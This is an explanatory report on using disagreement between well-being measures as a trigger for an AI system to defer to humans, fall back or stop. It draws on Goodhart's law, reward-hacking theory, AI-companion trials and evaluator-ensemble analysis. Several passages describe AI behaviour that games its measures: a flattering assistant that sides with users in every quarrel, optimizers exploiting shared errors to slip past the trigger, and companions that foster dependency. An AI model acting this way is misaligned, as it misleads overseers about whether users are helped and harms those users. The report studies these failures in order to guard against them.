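# Disagreement between well-being measures as a signal to ask a human, fall back or stop

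## How a disagreement trigger works

A disagreement trigger is a safeguard for AI systems that try to leave people better off. Such a system cannot observe well-being directly, so it relies on well-being measures, which are observable quantities used to judge how well someone's life or experience is going, such as a survey answer or a detected smile. These measures usually agree. People who enjoy a conversation, for example, tend to smile, rate it highly and come back for another. When the measures disagree by more than a set limit, the trigger makes the system hand the decision to a human, switch to a cautious way of acting or stop.

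### What the measures observe

Well-being measures fall into five broad kinds.

| Kind | What it observes | Example with an AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Report now | What people say about an experience during it or just after | A click on "satisfied" when a chat ends |
| Report later | What they say days, weeks or months afterwards | A follow-up survey on how life is going |
| Expression | Outward signs of feeling in the face or voice | A smile that a camera detects |
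| Physiology | Responses of the body | Heart rate from a watch |
| Choice and use | What people pick, repeat or return to | Opening the app again the next day |

Each measure can mislead on its own. A bored user may answer a survey at random, and a polite one may smile at a bad joke. Measures of choice can also disagree with measures of feeling because of how the brain handles reward.

Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, review evidence that separate brain processes produce wanting, the pull towards a reward, and liking, the pleasure of having it. The brain chemical dopamine drives wanting. Rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the relevant regions never sought food of their own accord, yet their faces still showed the normal "liking" reaction when experimenters put a sweet solution in their mouths. In a study of people who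 used cocaine, one button delivered a very small dose and another delivered only saline. The participants felt nothing, showed no detectable cardiovascular effect and called both buttons worthless, but they still pressed the cocaine button more often. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* recounts that the researchers who discovered the split had believed until the late 1980s that wanting and liking necessarily went together. Some researchers still dispute the split. Rolls argues in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* that a single specification of the reward accounts for both, and that the dissociation is only apparent. Whatever the mechanism, people can go on choosing something they do not enjoy, and that behaviour is what matters more for a disagreement trigger.

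Something similar happens with AI companions. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports controlled trials with 3,534 people that adjusted a language model's internal activations to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", meaning warm, personal and invested in the user. In the larger trial, 2,028 British adults were asked to talk with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. At the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the lead had shrunk to 4 points. Sadness at the end of conversations grew, and it grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychosocial health, although the trial did not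 demonstrate harm to it either. A developer who looked only at first-day ratings would have picked a warm version, but comparing those ratings with attachment and health a month later would have given them a reason to pause.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A proxy is a measure used in place of what someone actually wants. An optimizer is any process that searches, by training, selection or planning, for actions or policies (rules for what to do in each situation) that score high on a measure. The search need not reach the best possible score; in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) count any search that tends to raise the proxy score.

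With chatbots, the optimizer is usually a training process, and the score often comes from a reward model, which is trained to predict human approval. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that this arrangement assumes that what users prefer in the moment reliably indicates what will benefit them over time. They contrast near-term gains with possible later harms. For instance, companionship from an AI may relieve loneliness this week but contribute to withdrawal from other people over a longer period. Approval ratings are far more likely to reflect the relief than the withdrawal.

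The general problem is named after the economist Charles Goodhart. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), he observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it "for control purposes". The more familiar wording is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes how, in systems that learn from reward, optimizing a proxy is expected to improve the true objective at first. Past some point, the correlation breaks down and further optimization makes the true objective worse. Proxy failure is any case where the proxy rises under optimization while the true objective stalls or falls.

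*Embedded Agency* distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law, and a smile detector can illustrate them all:

- In the regressional case the correlation is merely imperfect, so the conversations with the most smiles include many with people who smile easily.
- In the extremal case hard optimization leads somewhere unfamiliar, say an assistant that jokes without pause, where smiles no longer track contentment.
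- In the causal case the system produces smiles without touching whatever normally makes people smile.
- In the adversarial case something games the detector.

The extremal case is hard to detect by testing a proxy in advance, because the proxy may show no sign of trouble under weak optimization.

The harm from optimizing a proxy depends on the proxy's error. Suppose the proxy is M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is the error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed errors produce only a very weak version of Goodhart's law. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, huge errors are more common than huge successes. M and G then become negatively correlated among the top values of M, so pushing M higher does harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) models optimization as keeping only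 the cases where M exceeds a rising cut-off. As the cut-off rises, the expected value of G climbs to its maximum if there is no Goodhart effect, but sinks to its minimum in the strong case. In the weak case, M and G cease to be correlated.

M rises in all of these cases, so someone who watches only M cannot tell them apart. This is the reason to add a second measure with a different error.

### The four design choices

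Building a trigger means settling four things: the measures, the disagreement statistic, the threshold and the response.

The measures should be likely to fail in different ways. It also helps if at least one is held out, meaning the developer uses it for checking and never for training or selection.

The disagreement statistic turns several scores into one number. A simple version puts the measures on a common scale and subtracts the lowest from the highest. If zᵢ(a) is the score that measure i gives to action a, then

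D(a) = maxᵢ zᵢ(a) − minᵢ zᵢ(a),

and the trigger fires when D(a) is greater than a threshold τ.

That threshold has to leave room for ordinary disagreement. Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions "hackable" if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. They prove that, over the set of all policies, including those that act partly at random, every pair of reward functions is hackable unless one of them is constant or the two rank all policies identically. They defined the term for a proxy and a true reward, but the definition is symmetric, so it also applies to two proxies. Two well-being measures that work as reward functions will therefore conflict somewhere unless one of those exceptions holds, and a trigger that tolerates no conflict would sooner or later halt a system that was doing nothing wrong.

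The system can respond to the alarm by deferring, which means handing the decision to a human. It can also switch to a fallback policy, a cautious way of acting chosen in advance, until someone has investigated, or it can stop.

### One round with an assistant

Suppose a company runs an assistant that gives personal advice and has trained two candidates to replace the current version. It tries each candidate on a small group of volunteers and records a satisfaction click, a smile detected by the phone's camera, and a report a month later on how things are going. The invented figures below show the change from the current version in standard deviations, so that measures with different scales can be compared.

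| | Click | Smile | Report a month later | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | +1.0 | +0.8 | −0.6 | +0.4 | 1.6 |
| Candidate B | +0.5 | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.4 | 0.2 |

With a threshold of 1.0, the trigger fires for candidate A but not for candidate B. The company keeps the current version running instead of A and sends a sample of A's conversations to reviewers. The reviewers might find that A takes the user's side in every quarrel, which pleases users at the time but leads them to lose a friend later.

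Averaging the measures would not have revealed this, because both candidates average +0.4. Giving the later report more weight would make candidate A lose, but the weighted average would still be a target, and the next round of training would reinforce whatever raised it. The trigger uses the spread among the measures to check whether that target can be trusted. A company can use both by picking the candidate with the highest average among those that don't set off the trigger.

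In this example, the later report takes a month to arrive, so the comparison suits decisions about whole versions of an assistant better than decisions about single replies. To check a reply before sending it, the company would need a model that predicts the later report from the conversation so far, and that model would add its own errors.

The gap also does not show which measure is wrong. Suppose a blunter candidate tells people things they would prefer not to hear. Clicks and smiles fall, the later report rises, and the gap is again 1.6. This sets off the same alarm as candidate A, though the company may well want to adopt this one. A trigger that automatically rejected every such candidate would favour bland advice.

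### Where the idea comes from

*Query by Committee*, a 1992 paper by the physicists Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, uses a formal version of this idea to choose which questions a learning program should ask. The method trains several learners, the "committee", on the same examples. It then finds an input that half the committee classifies as positive and half as negative, and asks a teacher for the correct answer. In one of the paper's toy problems, a guessing game about a hidden number, splitting the committee evenly nearly halves the remaining range with each question. The error therefore falls exponentially with the number of questions, much faster than with randomly chosen ones. Earlier work had used a committee's consensus to improve predictions, as averaging does, while Seung and colleagues used its disagreement to decide when to ask, as a trigger does. A human reviewer judging what is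 good for a stranger is less reliable than their teacher, who was always right.

Engineers apply the same reasoning to redundant sensors. The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down when a sensor reported a high angle of attack, the angle at which the aircraft meets the oncoming air. A review by the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), found that erroneous data from a single sensor activated MCAS before the Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines crashes, which killed 346 people. The redesigned software compares the aircraft's two sensors. If their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees, MCAS does not activate and an indicator alerts the pilots, as Boeing's *737 max software updates* explains. The four design choices in this case are the two sensors, the difference between their readings, the limit of 5.5 degrees, and a response that combines a fallback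 with a warning to humans. The FAA also found that the original disagreement alert worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display, so on some aircraft the sensors could disagree without alerting the crew.

The comparison with well-being is limited because both sensors measure one physical quantity, and a technician can set a sensor to a known angle and check its reading. Researchers can't check a well-being measure this way because they can't set a person's happiness to a known level.

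AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what people intend, extended the idea from readings to values. "Happiness" is a label for several features that normally occur together, including an inner feeling, a smile and a favourable survey answer. If these features always coincide in a system's training examples, the examples cannot show which of them its designers cared about. When the features separate, the system should act conservatively or ask, and it should take special care if its own actions caused the separation. One proposal measures the divergence by comparing what a system could gain from pursuing each candidate reward alone with what it could gain from pursuing a mixture. Detecting the separation may be easier than deciding how to respond, because a system that stops at every conflict gets nothing done, and its operators will be tempted to loosen the rule.

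### The case for asking again later

Any such trigger needs a measure that covers more than the conversation, and commercial assistants rarely have one. In *Position* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Anderson, Kumar and colleagues argue that providers should offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode that they optimize and evaluate for long-term well-being. They propose following up with consenting users days or weeks after a conversation. Providers would use the answers first for evaluation and then, "where validated", as training signals. For study-level evaluation, they suggest the established Satisfaction with Life Scale, which asks people for an overall judgement of their lives, and PERMA Profiler, which covers several dimensions of flourishing. They cite OpenAI's withdrawal of overly flattering updates as a sign that approval is an unsafe target.

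Anderson and colleagues address the main objections, which are that follow-up answers are noisy and sparse, that collecting them can intrude on privacy, and that a system that aims at someone's long-term good may become paternalistic. They reply that participation should be voluntary, data collection should be minimal, and users should be able to overrule the assistant. They add that the current alternative is optimization for engagement and retention, which nobody audits. This reply is reasonable, but their second step creates a problem for a disagreement trigger. Once a follow-up survey becomes a training signal, the system is optimized for it too, so it is no longer a held-out measure. A provider that took both steps would need to keep another measure out of training.

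Whether a disagreement trigger is worth using depends partly on how well disagreement indicates failure. Measures can disagree when nothing has gone wrong, as when an athlete in a hard training session feels intense discomfort alongside pride, an example from Anderson and colleagues. It also depends on where the threshold is set, which has to balance false alarms that use up reviewers' time against missed failures that leave people worse off. Finally, an optimizer might be able to avoid setting off the trigger by exploiting an error that all the measures share, which would raise them all at once.

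## What counts as disagreement between well-being measures

In the example above, candidate A's gap was the difference between the change in clicks and the change in the report a month later. The company could also have compared levels (where users stand on each measure at one moment) or rankings (the order in which each measure places the options). These comparisons can give different answers about the same people.

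### A common scale

A satisfaction rating may run from 1 to 5 and a life-satisfaction answer from 0 to 10, so subtracting one from the other means nothing. The usual remedy is to subtract each measure's mean, μ, and divide by its standard deviation, σ, which describes how widely the answers spread:

z = (x − μ) / σ.

Suppose ratings average 4.2 with a standard deviation of 0.4, and life satisfaction averages 7 with a standard deviation of 2. A user whose ratings average 4.6 and who answers 8 on life satisfaction is then 1 standard deviation above average on ratings and 0.5 above on life satisfaction, a gap of 0.5 standard deviations.

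For *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (2025), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues paid people in two large trials to leave the platforms temporarily. They asked participants how much of the time in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious, coded each answer from 0 to 4 and standardized it. They then reversed the sign for depression and anxiety so that a higher number always meant a better state. Without that step, a disagreement trigger would fire whenever someone became happier and less depressed.

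They also took the mean and spread from the control groups alone. A trigger needs a fixed reference group for the same reason. If a company recalculated the mean from its latest users, a rise in clicks that affected everyone equally would not show up in the scores, because the mean would rise with it.

Z-scores put measures on a common scale, but they don't make one standard deviation of clicks as important as one standard deviation of life satisfaction. If nearly everyone gives five stars, the standard deviation is tiny, so a trivial drop in ratings produces a large z-score. Rankings avoid this problem because they use only the order of the options, but they treat a faint preference the same as a strong one.

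### Levels, changes and rankings

The invented figures below show three users before and after a company gives them a new assistant. All scores are in standard deviations.

| User | Smile | Satisfaction | Gap in level afterwards | Gap in change | Higher with the new assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | −1.0 to −0.8 | +0.8 to +1.0 | 1.8 | 0 | Both measures |
| Tom | −1.0 to +0.5 | +1.0 to +0.5 | 0 | 2.0 | Smile only |
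| Ruth | 0 to +1.5 | 0 to +0.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | Both measures |

Ines rarely smiles, and the gap between her two scores was just as wide before the new assistant arrived. A trigger that compared levels would fire for her whatever the assistant did. It would miss Tom, whose two scores now match even though he smiles more and is less satisfied than before. Ruth is better off on both measures, but by different amounts. With a threshold of 1.0, a trigger that compared changes would fire for her, but one that compared rankings would not.

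A trigger is used to judge the effects of an action, so changes and rankings usually suit it better than levels. However, a change is calculated from two readings, so it includes the random error of both.

### Averages can hide individuals

Suppose half of an assistant's users score 1 higher than before on clicks and 1 lower on a later report, and the other half do the reverse. Neither average changes, so the gap between the averages is zero, although every user has a gap of 2. The gap between two averages can never exceed the average size of the individual gaps, and it is smaller whenever people's gaps are in opposite directions.

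In a four-week trial of more and less "relationship-seeking" AI, Kirk and colleagues estimated each participant's trend in liking, from daily ratings of how likeable and engaging the AI was, and in wanting, from weekly ratings of sadness that the conversations had ended. They found that the two trends diverged in both directions across participants.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
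| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The 23.0% who wanted the AI more while liking it less show the pattern that the researchers associate with dependency. In an average over everyone, the 13.8% with the opposite pattern would offset some of them. For every 23 people who talked with a relationship-seeking version of the AI instead of a cold one, about one more showed the dependency pattern. The increase was one in every 11 when people who discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking version were compared with people who discussed politics with a cold one.

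These percentages reflect only the direction of each trend, so someone whose liking fell slightly counts the same as someone whose liking collapsed. The rise in sadness also came mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Even so, a developer who compared only averages could not have known that more than a third of users had diverging trends.

### Three causes of a gap

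A gap may come from noise, which is random error in the readings. It may come from a measure that no longer tracks what it is supposed to track. Or both measures may work properly and track different goods. Let gᵢ be the good that measure i tracks when it works, and eᵢ its error, both on the common scale. For two measures,

z₁ − z₂ = (g₁ − g₂) + (e₁ − e₂).

The trigger uses only the left side of this equation, so it fires the same way whichever term on the right is large. Noise is the part of the error that averages out over repeated measurements, while the error from a failing measure persists. If the goods differ, the gap remains even when both errors are zero.

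Repeating the measurements can rule out noise, but it cannot show whether one measure is failing or the two are measuring different goods. Telling these apart requires some knowledge of how each measure works. It also helps to ask whether the person concerned would stand by both readings.

A person whose facial muscles are paralyzed may report a happy life while a smile detector gives the lowest possible score. A second recording will give the same result, because the person's face can no longer show what they feel. The smile measure fails for this person, so a reviewer can safely ignore it.

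A person who takes a drug more and more often but enjoys it less is a harder case, because the readings of use and enjoyment are both accurate. The mistake is to infer well-being from repeated use. The cocaine users described earlier kept pressing a button that they called worthless, and they would probably not have cited their presses as evidence that the button was good for them. If a system counted each use as a success, the result would be proxy failure, with use rising while the person's life got worse.

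A new parent may sleep four hours a night, report low mood for most of the day and also report a deeply meaningful life. Both reports are accurate, and the parent would stand by them and probably give much the same answers next week. This disagreement is a conflict of values rather than a proxy failure. An engineer who adjusted one of the measures to close the gap would remove accurate information about the parent's life. Someone still has to decide how much mood and meaning should each count, and measuring them more precisely will not settle that.

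### Confusion and conflict

*Conservatism in neocortex-like AGIs* makes a similar distinction between confusion and conflict within an AI system. The essay discusses a hypothetical artificial general intelligence, an AI with broadly human-like abilities, that works on some of the same principles as the human brain. This agent is confused when two of its internal models, both with good track records, make contradictory predictions about the same situation. It is conflicted when it considers a plan whose parts are logically compatible, but one has a very high predicted reward and another a very negative one. The essay's example of conflict is the trolley problem, in which someone can save several people by an act that kills one. "I will save lives" and "I will cause a death" are both true of that act, so the agent has no factual contradiction to resolve.

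The same split between confusion and conflict applies to well-being measures. If a smile detector and a mood survey are both meant to measure how someone feels at this moment, and one is high while the other is low, at least one of them is wrong, so this is confusion. The new parent is a case of conflict, since low mood and high meaning do not contradict each other. A check for contradictory predictions alone would miss the parent's case. The simple gap between standardized scores flags both cases but does not distinguish them.

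The essay treats conflict as more important than confusion and says it is unclear what should follow a general alarm for confusion. The cause might be a breakdown in the concepts that the agent's controls depend on, or it might be a narrow misunderstanding about proteins.

Some writers doubt that a reviewer can always say which measure is wrong. *Goodhart*, an essay on AI systems that learn human values, argues that people have no single set of true values to measure against. An observer can model the same person in several acceptable ways and infer somewhat different values from each model. Those values can be compared only with one another, and when they differ, none of them has to be mistaken. The essay grants that treating measures as faulty proxies for true values works for easy problems. The frozen face is one of these. The objection is stronger when a system has moved people into circumstances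 so strange that the models no longer agree on what those people want.

### Measures that cannot be maximized together

Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, use the term model splintering for cases where the features bundled together in a concept such as happiness no longer occur together. Their example is death, which people once defined as the heart stopping. That definition worked because a stopped heart went along with permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain. Modern surgery ended that correlation, so a police AI that still used the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons. When the affected concept is part of a system's goal, they call the problem value splintering, which is also known as reward splintering.

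The proposal mentioned earlier for measuring this divergence has a formula:

Σᵣ f(r) m(r) − m(Σᵣ f(r) r).

The symbols have the following meanings:

- r is a candidate reward function, one of several ways of scoring outcomes that fit the examples people have labelled. "Clicks on satisfied" and "smiles" could be two of them.
- f(r) is the weight of that candidate. The proposal sets it to exp(−d(r, R) − c(r)), where R is the reward in the labelled examples, d(r, R) is how far r departs from R on those examples, and c(r) is how complex r is. Candidates that fit well and are simple to state get more weight.
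- m(r) is the highest expected score on r that the system could reach if it set out to maximize r.
- Σᵣ adds up the results for all the candidates.

The first term is the total if the system could use the best policy for each candidate separately. The second is the highest total that a single policy can reach on the weighted mixture. The difference is never negative, because no policy can score higher on a candidate than the best policy for that candidate. When the difference passes a threshold, the system treats the reward as splintered.

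The following example uses invented scores and gives each of two measures a weight of one half. Each pair lists a policy's score on the first measure, then on the second.

| Policies available | First term | Best score on the mixture | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) and (0, 10) | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| The same, plus (8, 8) | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| The same, plus (10, 10) | 10 | 10 | 0 |

In the first row, the system must accept a lower score on one measure to maximize the other. The compromise in the second row avoids most of that loss, and the policy added in the third row avoids all of it.

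The formula therefore tests whether the measures can be maximized together, and a result of zero does not mean that they are right. The difference is zero whether the policy that scores (10, 10) is an assistant that helps people mend friendships or one that keeps them in a pleasant stupor and teaches them to praise it. A large difference is also ambiguous, because it could come from a broken smile detector or from a real trade-off between rest and meaning.

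The formula also describes the whole set of available policies, whereas the gap D(a) from the previous section describes one action. The policy that scores (10, 0) still has a gap of 10 after the perfect policy becomes available. A company checking an assistant before release therefore needs that assistant's gap, even if it knows that a better assistant exists.

The result depends on how each measure is scaled. Multiplying every score on the second measure by ten gives the first two policies scores of (10, 0) and (0, 100), and the compromise (8, 80). The first term is now 55. The compromise scores 44 on the mixture, less than the 50 scored by the policy that maximizes the second measure alone. The difference is 5 with or without the compromise, so the formula no longer reflects whether a good compromise exists.

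The weights matter just as much. With weights of 0.95 and 0.05 rather than one half each, the difference in the first row of the table falls from 5 to 0.5. Such uneven weights could easily arise, because the formula penalizes complexity and "clicked satisfied" is far simpler to specify than "has a life that is going well". A trigger built on the formula might fail to fire because the measure that mattered most had almost no weight.

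### Choice and predicted happiness

In ordinary decisions, people mostly say they would choose the option they think would make them happier. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (2012), Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues asked 2,699 people about hypothetical decisions. The participants were patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, Cornell University students and a nationally representative sample of American adults. One decision was between a job that paid $80,000 and allowed 7.5 hours of sleep and a job that paid $140,000 and allowed about 6. When the same people said both which option they would choose and which they thought would give them more happiness or life satisfaction, the two answers matched 83% of the time.

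The mismatches were far from random. The figures below come from the Cornell students and leave out those who expected no difference in happiness.

| First option or second option | Happier with the first, would choose the second | Happier with the second, would choose the first |
|---|---|---|
| Apple or orange | 3% | 2% |
| Visiting family or saving money | 12% | 5% |
| More sleep or more income | 23% | 1% |
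| A sociable college or a selective one | 22% | 3% |
| Following an interest or a practical career | 35% | 3% |

The economists included the fruit choice as a check, since little besides enjoyment should matter there. Its few reversals split almost evenly in each direction, as you would expect from random error. In the other rows, most of the reversals run one way. They also surveyed 230 students twice, weeks or months apart, to estimate the random error and correct for it. After the correction, the students' own happiness was still by far the best single predictor of their choices, but a sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status helped explain choices that it did not.

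Most of these reversals look like the new parent's case. Only 7% of the students said that any reversals they had made were mistakes, although 23% thought they would regret them. But psychologists often equate welfare with experienced happiness, and some interpret such reversals as errors in which people give too much weight to things they can easily count, such as pay. On that view, choice is a failing measure and the students failed to recognize their own mistakes. Neither the survey nor a trigger can show which view is correct.

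Asking the same person both questions seems to exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. The average difference between the share choosing an option and the share expecting to be happier with it was 10.8 percentage points when the same people answered both questions, and 7.4 when separate groups answered one each. Another weakness is that the choices were hypothetical. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues addressed this in *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* by surveying 561 medical students who had just submitted their real rankings of hospital training posts. The students' choices and expected well-being again implied substantially different trade-offs between features such as prestige. Answers about life satisfaction were closer to the students' choices than answers about felt happiness were.

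The rate of disagreement also depends on which options are offered. In the 2012 study, some of the Denver patients chose between leaving a legacy and earning more, at three levels of income. About 12% showed a reversal at each level, but 22% showed one at at least one of the three. An optimizer that searches many options is therefore likely to find more disagreement than a survey with one fixed offer per question.

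### Leaving Facebook

For social media, choice looks like the weaker measure of well-being. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomized experiment in which people deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm election. They socialized more with family and friends, and their reported well-being rose. If their earlier use had been a reliable sign that Facebook was good for them, their well-being should have fallen.

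After trying life without Facebook, people used it much less than before and valued it less, so their choices moved closer to the survey answers. This suggests that at least some of their earlier use came from habit or a poor forecast, rather than from a benefit the survey had missed. It also suggests that reviewers can check which measure shifts when people gain experience of both options.

The disagreement was real but probably small. In the much larger trials of 2020, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, Allcott and colleagues compared people who left for six weeks with people who left for one. The longer break improved emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram, but the Instagram result was not statistically significant after correction for the many outcomes tested. By comparison, psychological interventions improve emotional state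 by about 0.27 on average. A trigger with a threshold of 1.0 on average changes would never have fired. Exploratory analysis linked the Facebook effect to people over 35 and the Instagram effect to women under 25, so the averages may understate the effect on those groups.

### AI companions

In surveys of chatbot users, use and reported well-being also disagree for some kinds of use. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that people who used chatbots more intensively reported higher well-being, but those who used them mainly for companionship reported lower well-being at the same intensity. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed Character.AI users over time and found that the heaviest users at the start were the most likely to be using chatbots later. Sustained companionship use was associated with lower well-being, which the paper linked to less contact with other people. Neither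 study establishes the direction of cause, because people whose lives are going badly may turn to a companion chatbot and keep using it.

Kirk and colleagues avoided that problem by randomly assigning the versions of their AI. Relationship-seeking versions left people in a slightly better mood after each conversation, by 2.5 percentage points, but this advantage shrank over the month. These versions also raised people's intention to seek AI companionship by 5.8 points. Participants did not find them more helpful than the cold versions, and the gain in mood did not extend to the health measures described earlier.

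Even the signs of attachment did not all agree. When the researchers offered participants a chance to say goodbye to the AI, which took a little unpaid time, 44% accepted, and they had reported much more sadness than those who declined. But the relationship-seeking versions, which had raised sadness, did not receive more goodbyes on average, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. Of those people, 15.8% felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions. People probably had different motives for saying goodbye depending on the AI, so a company that used goodbyes to measure attachment would have had trouble interpreting them.

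## Which errors disagreement reveals and which it hides

The signs of attachment in that trial diverged, but measures can also err in the same direction. Candidate A in the first example flattered users by taking their side in every quarrel. Suppose the company had judged it by clicks, smiles and a same-day survey. All three measures might have risen by about the same amount, so the gap between them would have stayed small even if the flattery made users lose friends.

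### Shared error and own error

On a common scale, the score that measure i gives to an action is

zᵢ = G + c + uᵢ,

where G is true well-being, c is the shared error, which moves every measure equally, and uᵢ is the measure's own error. The average of J measures is

z̄ = G + c + ū,

where ū is the average of the own errors. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

zᵢ − z̄ = uᵢ − ū.

Both G and c have dropped out, so any statistic built from differences between the measures, including the highest score minus the lowest, depends only on own errors. The error of the average is c + ū, so adding more measures does not reduce the shared error. When measures track different goods, like the new parent's mood and sense of meaning, the gap between each good and overall well-being counts as own error here, even though neither reading is faulty.

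Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out the consequences for panels of AI judges that score another model's answers. The algebra is the same for well-being measures. Let V꜀ be the variance of the shared error and Vᵤ the variance of each own error, and suppose that all the errors are independent and average zero. Then

- the average of the measures has an error variance of V꜀ + Vᵤ/J;
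- the expected spread, meaning the average squared distance of the measures from their mean, is Vᵤ(J − 1)/J.

The average can therefore be accurate even when the measures disagree widely, and poor even when they agree closely. The invented figures below describe two panels of ten measures.

| | Shared error variance | Own error variance | Expected spread | Error variance of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
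| Panel A | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Panel B | 1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 1.01 |

Panel A has ten times the spread of panel B but about a tenth of the error. A trigger with the same threshold for both would fire far more often for panel A, even though it is more accurate.

Many real errors affect some measures and not others, and one unaffected measure is enough to create a gap between the highest and lowest scores. For example, if flattery adds 1 to three of five measures that would otherwise agree, the average rises by 0.6 and the gap is 1.

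Some shared errors don't affect the choice between actions. If every measure overstates a cheerful user's well-being by 2 whatever the assistant does, the ranking of actions stays the same. Afrin and Shihab distinguish such constant offsets from errors that depend on the answer being evaluated, because only the second kind can change which answer scores highest.

### The effective number of measures

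If each measure's error has variance σ² and the average correlation between two measures' errors is ρ, the error variance of the average is σ²/Jₑ, where

Jₑ = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ).

Jₑ, the effective number of measures, is the number of fully independent measures whose average would be as accurate as the average of the actual ones. Five measures with an error correlation of 0.6 count as 5/3.4, or about 1.5. Ten count as about 1.6, and however many there are, the effective number can't exceed 1/0.6, or about 1.7. In one of Afrin and Shihab's audits, four reward models counted as about 1.5.

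When some measures are much noisier than others, Afrin and Shihab calculate how many measures the set counts as by dividing the average of the measures' error variances by the error variance of their mean. This number can mislead. If two measures have a shared error variance of 0.5 and own error variances of 0.1 and 2, they count as 1.5 measures, but their average has an error variance of 1.03, compared with 0.6 for the better measure alone. A developer with these two measures would do better to score actions with the better one and keep the other as a check.

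### The identification limit

A developer might hope to estimate the shared error with enough data or cleverer statistics. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone can never be enough. Write each measure's whole error as eᵢ = c + uᵢ, and let h be any quantity that varies from action to action. Add h to true well-being and subtract it from every error:

zᵢ = G + eᵢ = (G + h) + (eᵢ − h).

No score has changed, so nothing calculated from the scores can change, including every average, correlation and gap. Their version requires h to average zero across the possible actions, which preserves the convention that errors average zero.

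The limit applies even to the question of which action is better. In the invented example below, three measures score two actions.

| | Scores | If the measures are nearly right | If they share a large error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 2.1, 2.0, 1.9 | Well-being 2; errors +0.1, 0, −0.1 | Well-being 1; errors +1.1, +1.0, +0.9 |
| Action B | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 | Well-being 1; errors 0, +0.1, −0.1 | Well-being 2; errors −1.0, −0.9, −1.1 |

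A is better for people in the third column, and B is better in the fourth. The scores and gaps are the same in both columns, and all three measures rank A higher. To choose between the columns, someone needs outside evidence or an assumption about how the errors behave, such as a well-supported assumption that one measure is free of the shared error.

### Optimizing one measure or the average

How much the gap grows under optimization depends on what the optimizer tries to raise. The two cases below are this report's own calculations. They use two measures and assume that well-being and all the errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. The variances are 1 for well-being, 0.5 for the shared error and 0.5 for each measure's own error. The optimizer searches until it finds an action that scores 4, which is about three standard deviations above average.

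With normal variables, each component's expected contribution to a high score is proportional to its variance. Measure one has a variance of 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2, so well-being accounts for half of a high score. The average of the two measures has a variance of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75, so well-being accounts for 1/1.75, or about 57%.

| Expected value | Measure one optimized until it reads 4 | Average optimized until it reads 4 |
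|---|---|---|
| Well-being | 2 | 2.29 |
| Shared error | 1 | 1.14 |
| Own error of measure one | 1 | 0.57 |
| Own error of measure two | 0 | 0.57 |
| Reading of measure two | 3 | 4 |
| Gap | 1 | 0 |

When the optimizer uses only measure one, the second measure rises more slowly, and the expected gap between them grows in proportion to measure one's reading. At a reading of 8, the gap would be 2. This gap understates how much measure one overstates well-being, because only half of the overstatement is measure one's own error and the second measure shares the rest.

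The gap is also hard to detect from a single action. Gaps between these two measures ordinarily have a standard deviation of 1, and they vary almost as much around their new average among the optimized actions. A trigger set at 2 would fire for about 5% of ordinary actions and 14% of optimized ones. Averaging the gap over 100 independent actions would make the change in the average clear.

When the optimizer uses the average of the two measures, the gap between them gives no sign of the resulting error. The gap is u₁ − u₂, while the average contains (u₁ + u₂)/2. If the own errors u₁ and u₂ are jointly normal with equal variances, these two quantities are uncorrelated and therefore independent. The gap then has the same distribution whether the average is 4, 8 or 40, and the trigger fires as often as it did before optimization. Some own error also goes undetected, because the search favours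 actions on which both own errors are high.

Well-being still improves in both cases, so the failure is one of overstatement. Someone who trusts the average expects 4 and gets 2.29. Afrin and Shihab bound this kind of overstatement for a search that picks the best of K candidates by average score. If the errors have tails no thicker than a normal distribution's, and leaving aside any constant offset, the expected overstatement is at most

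√(2V ln K),

where V is the error variance of the average for normal errors. In the example V is 0.75, so the bound is 2.6 for 100 candidates and 3.7 for 10,000. Even an unlimited supply of measures would only reduce V to 0.5, the variance of the shared error. The bound also holds for a search that adapts to earlier scores, provided the errors stay equally well behaved given everything the search has already learned. Training that changes the system and its evaluators together may break that condition.

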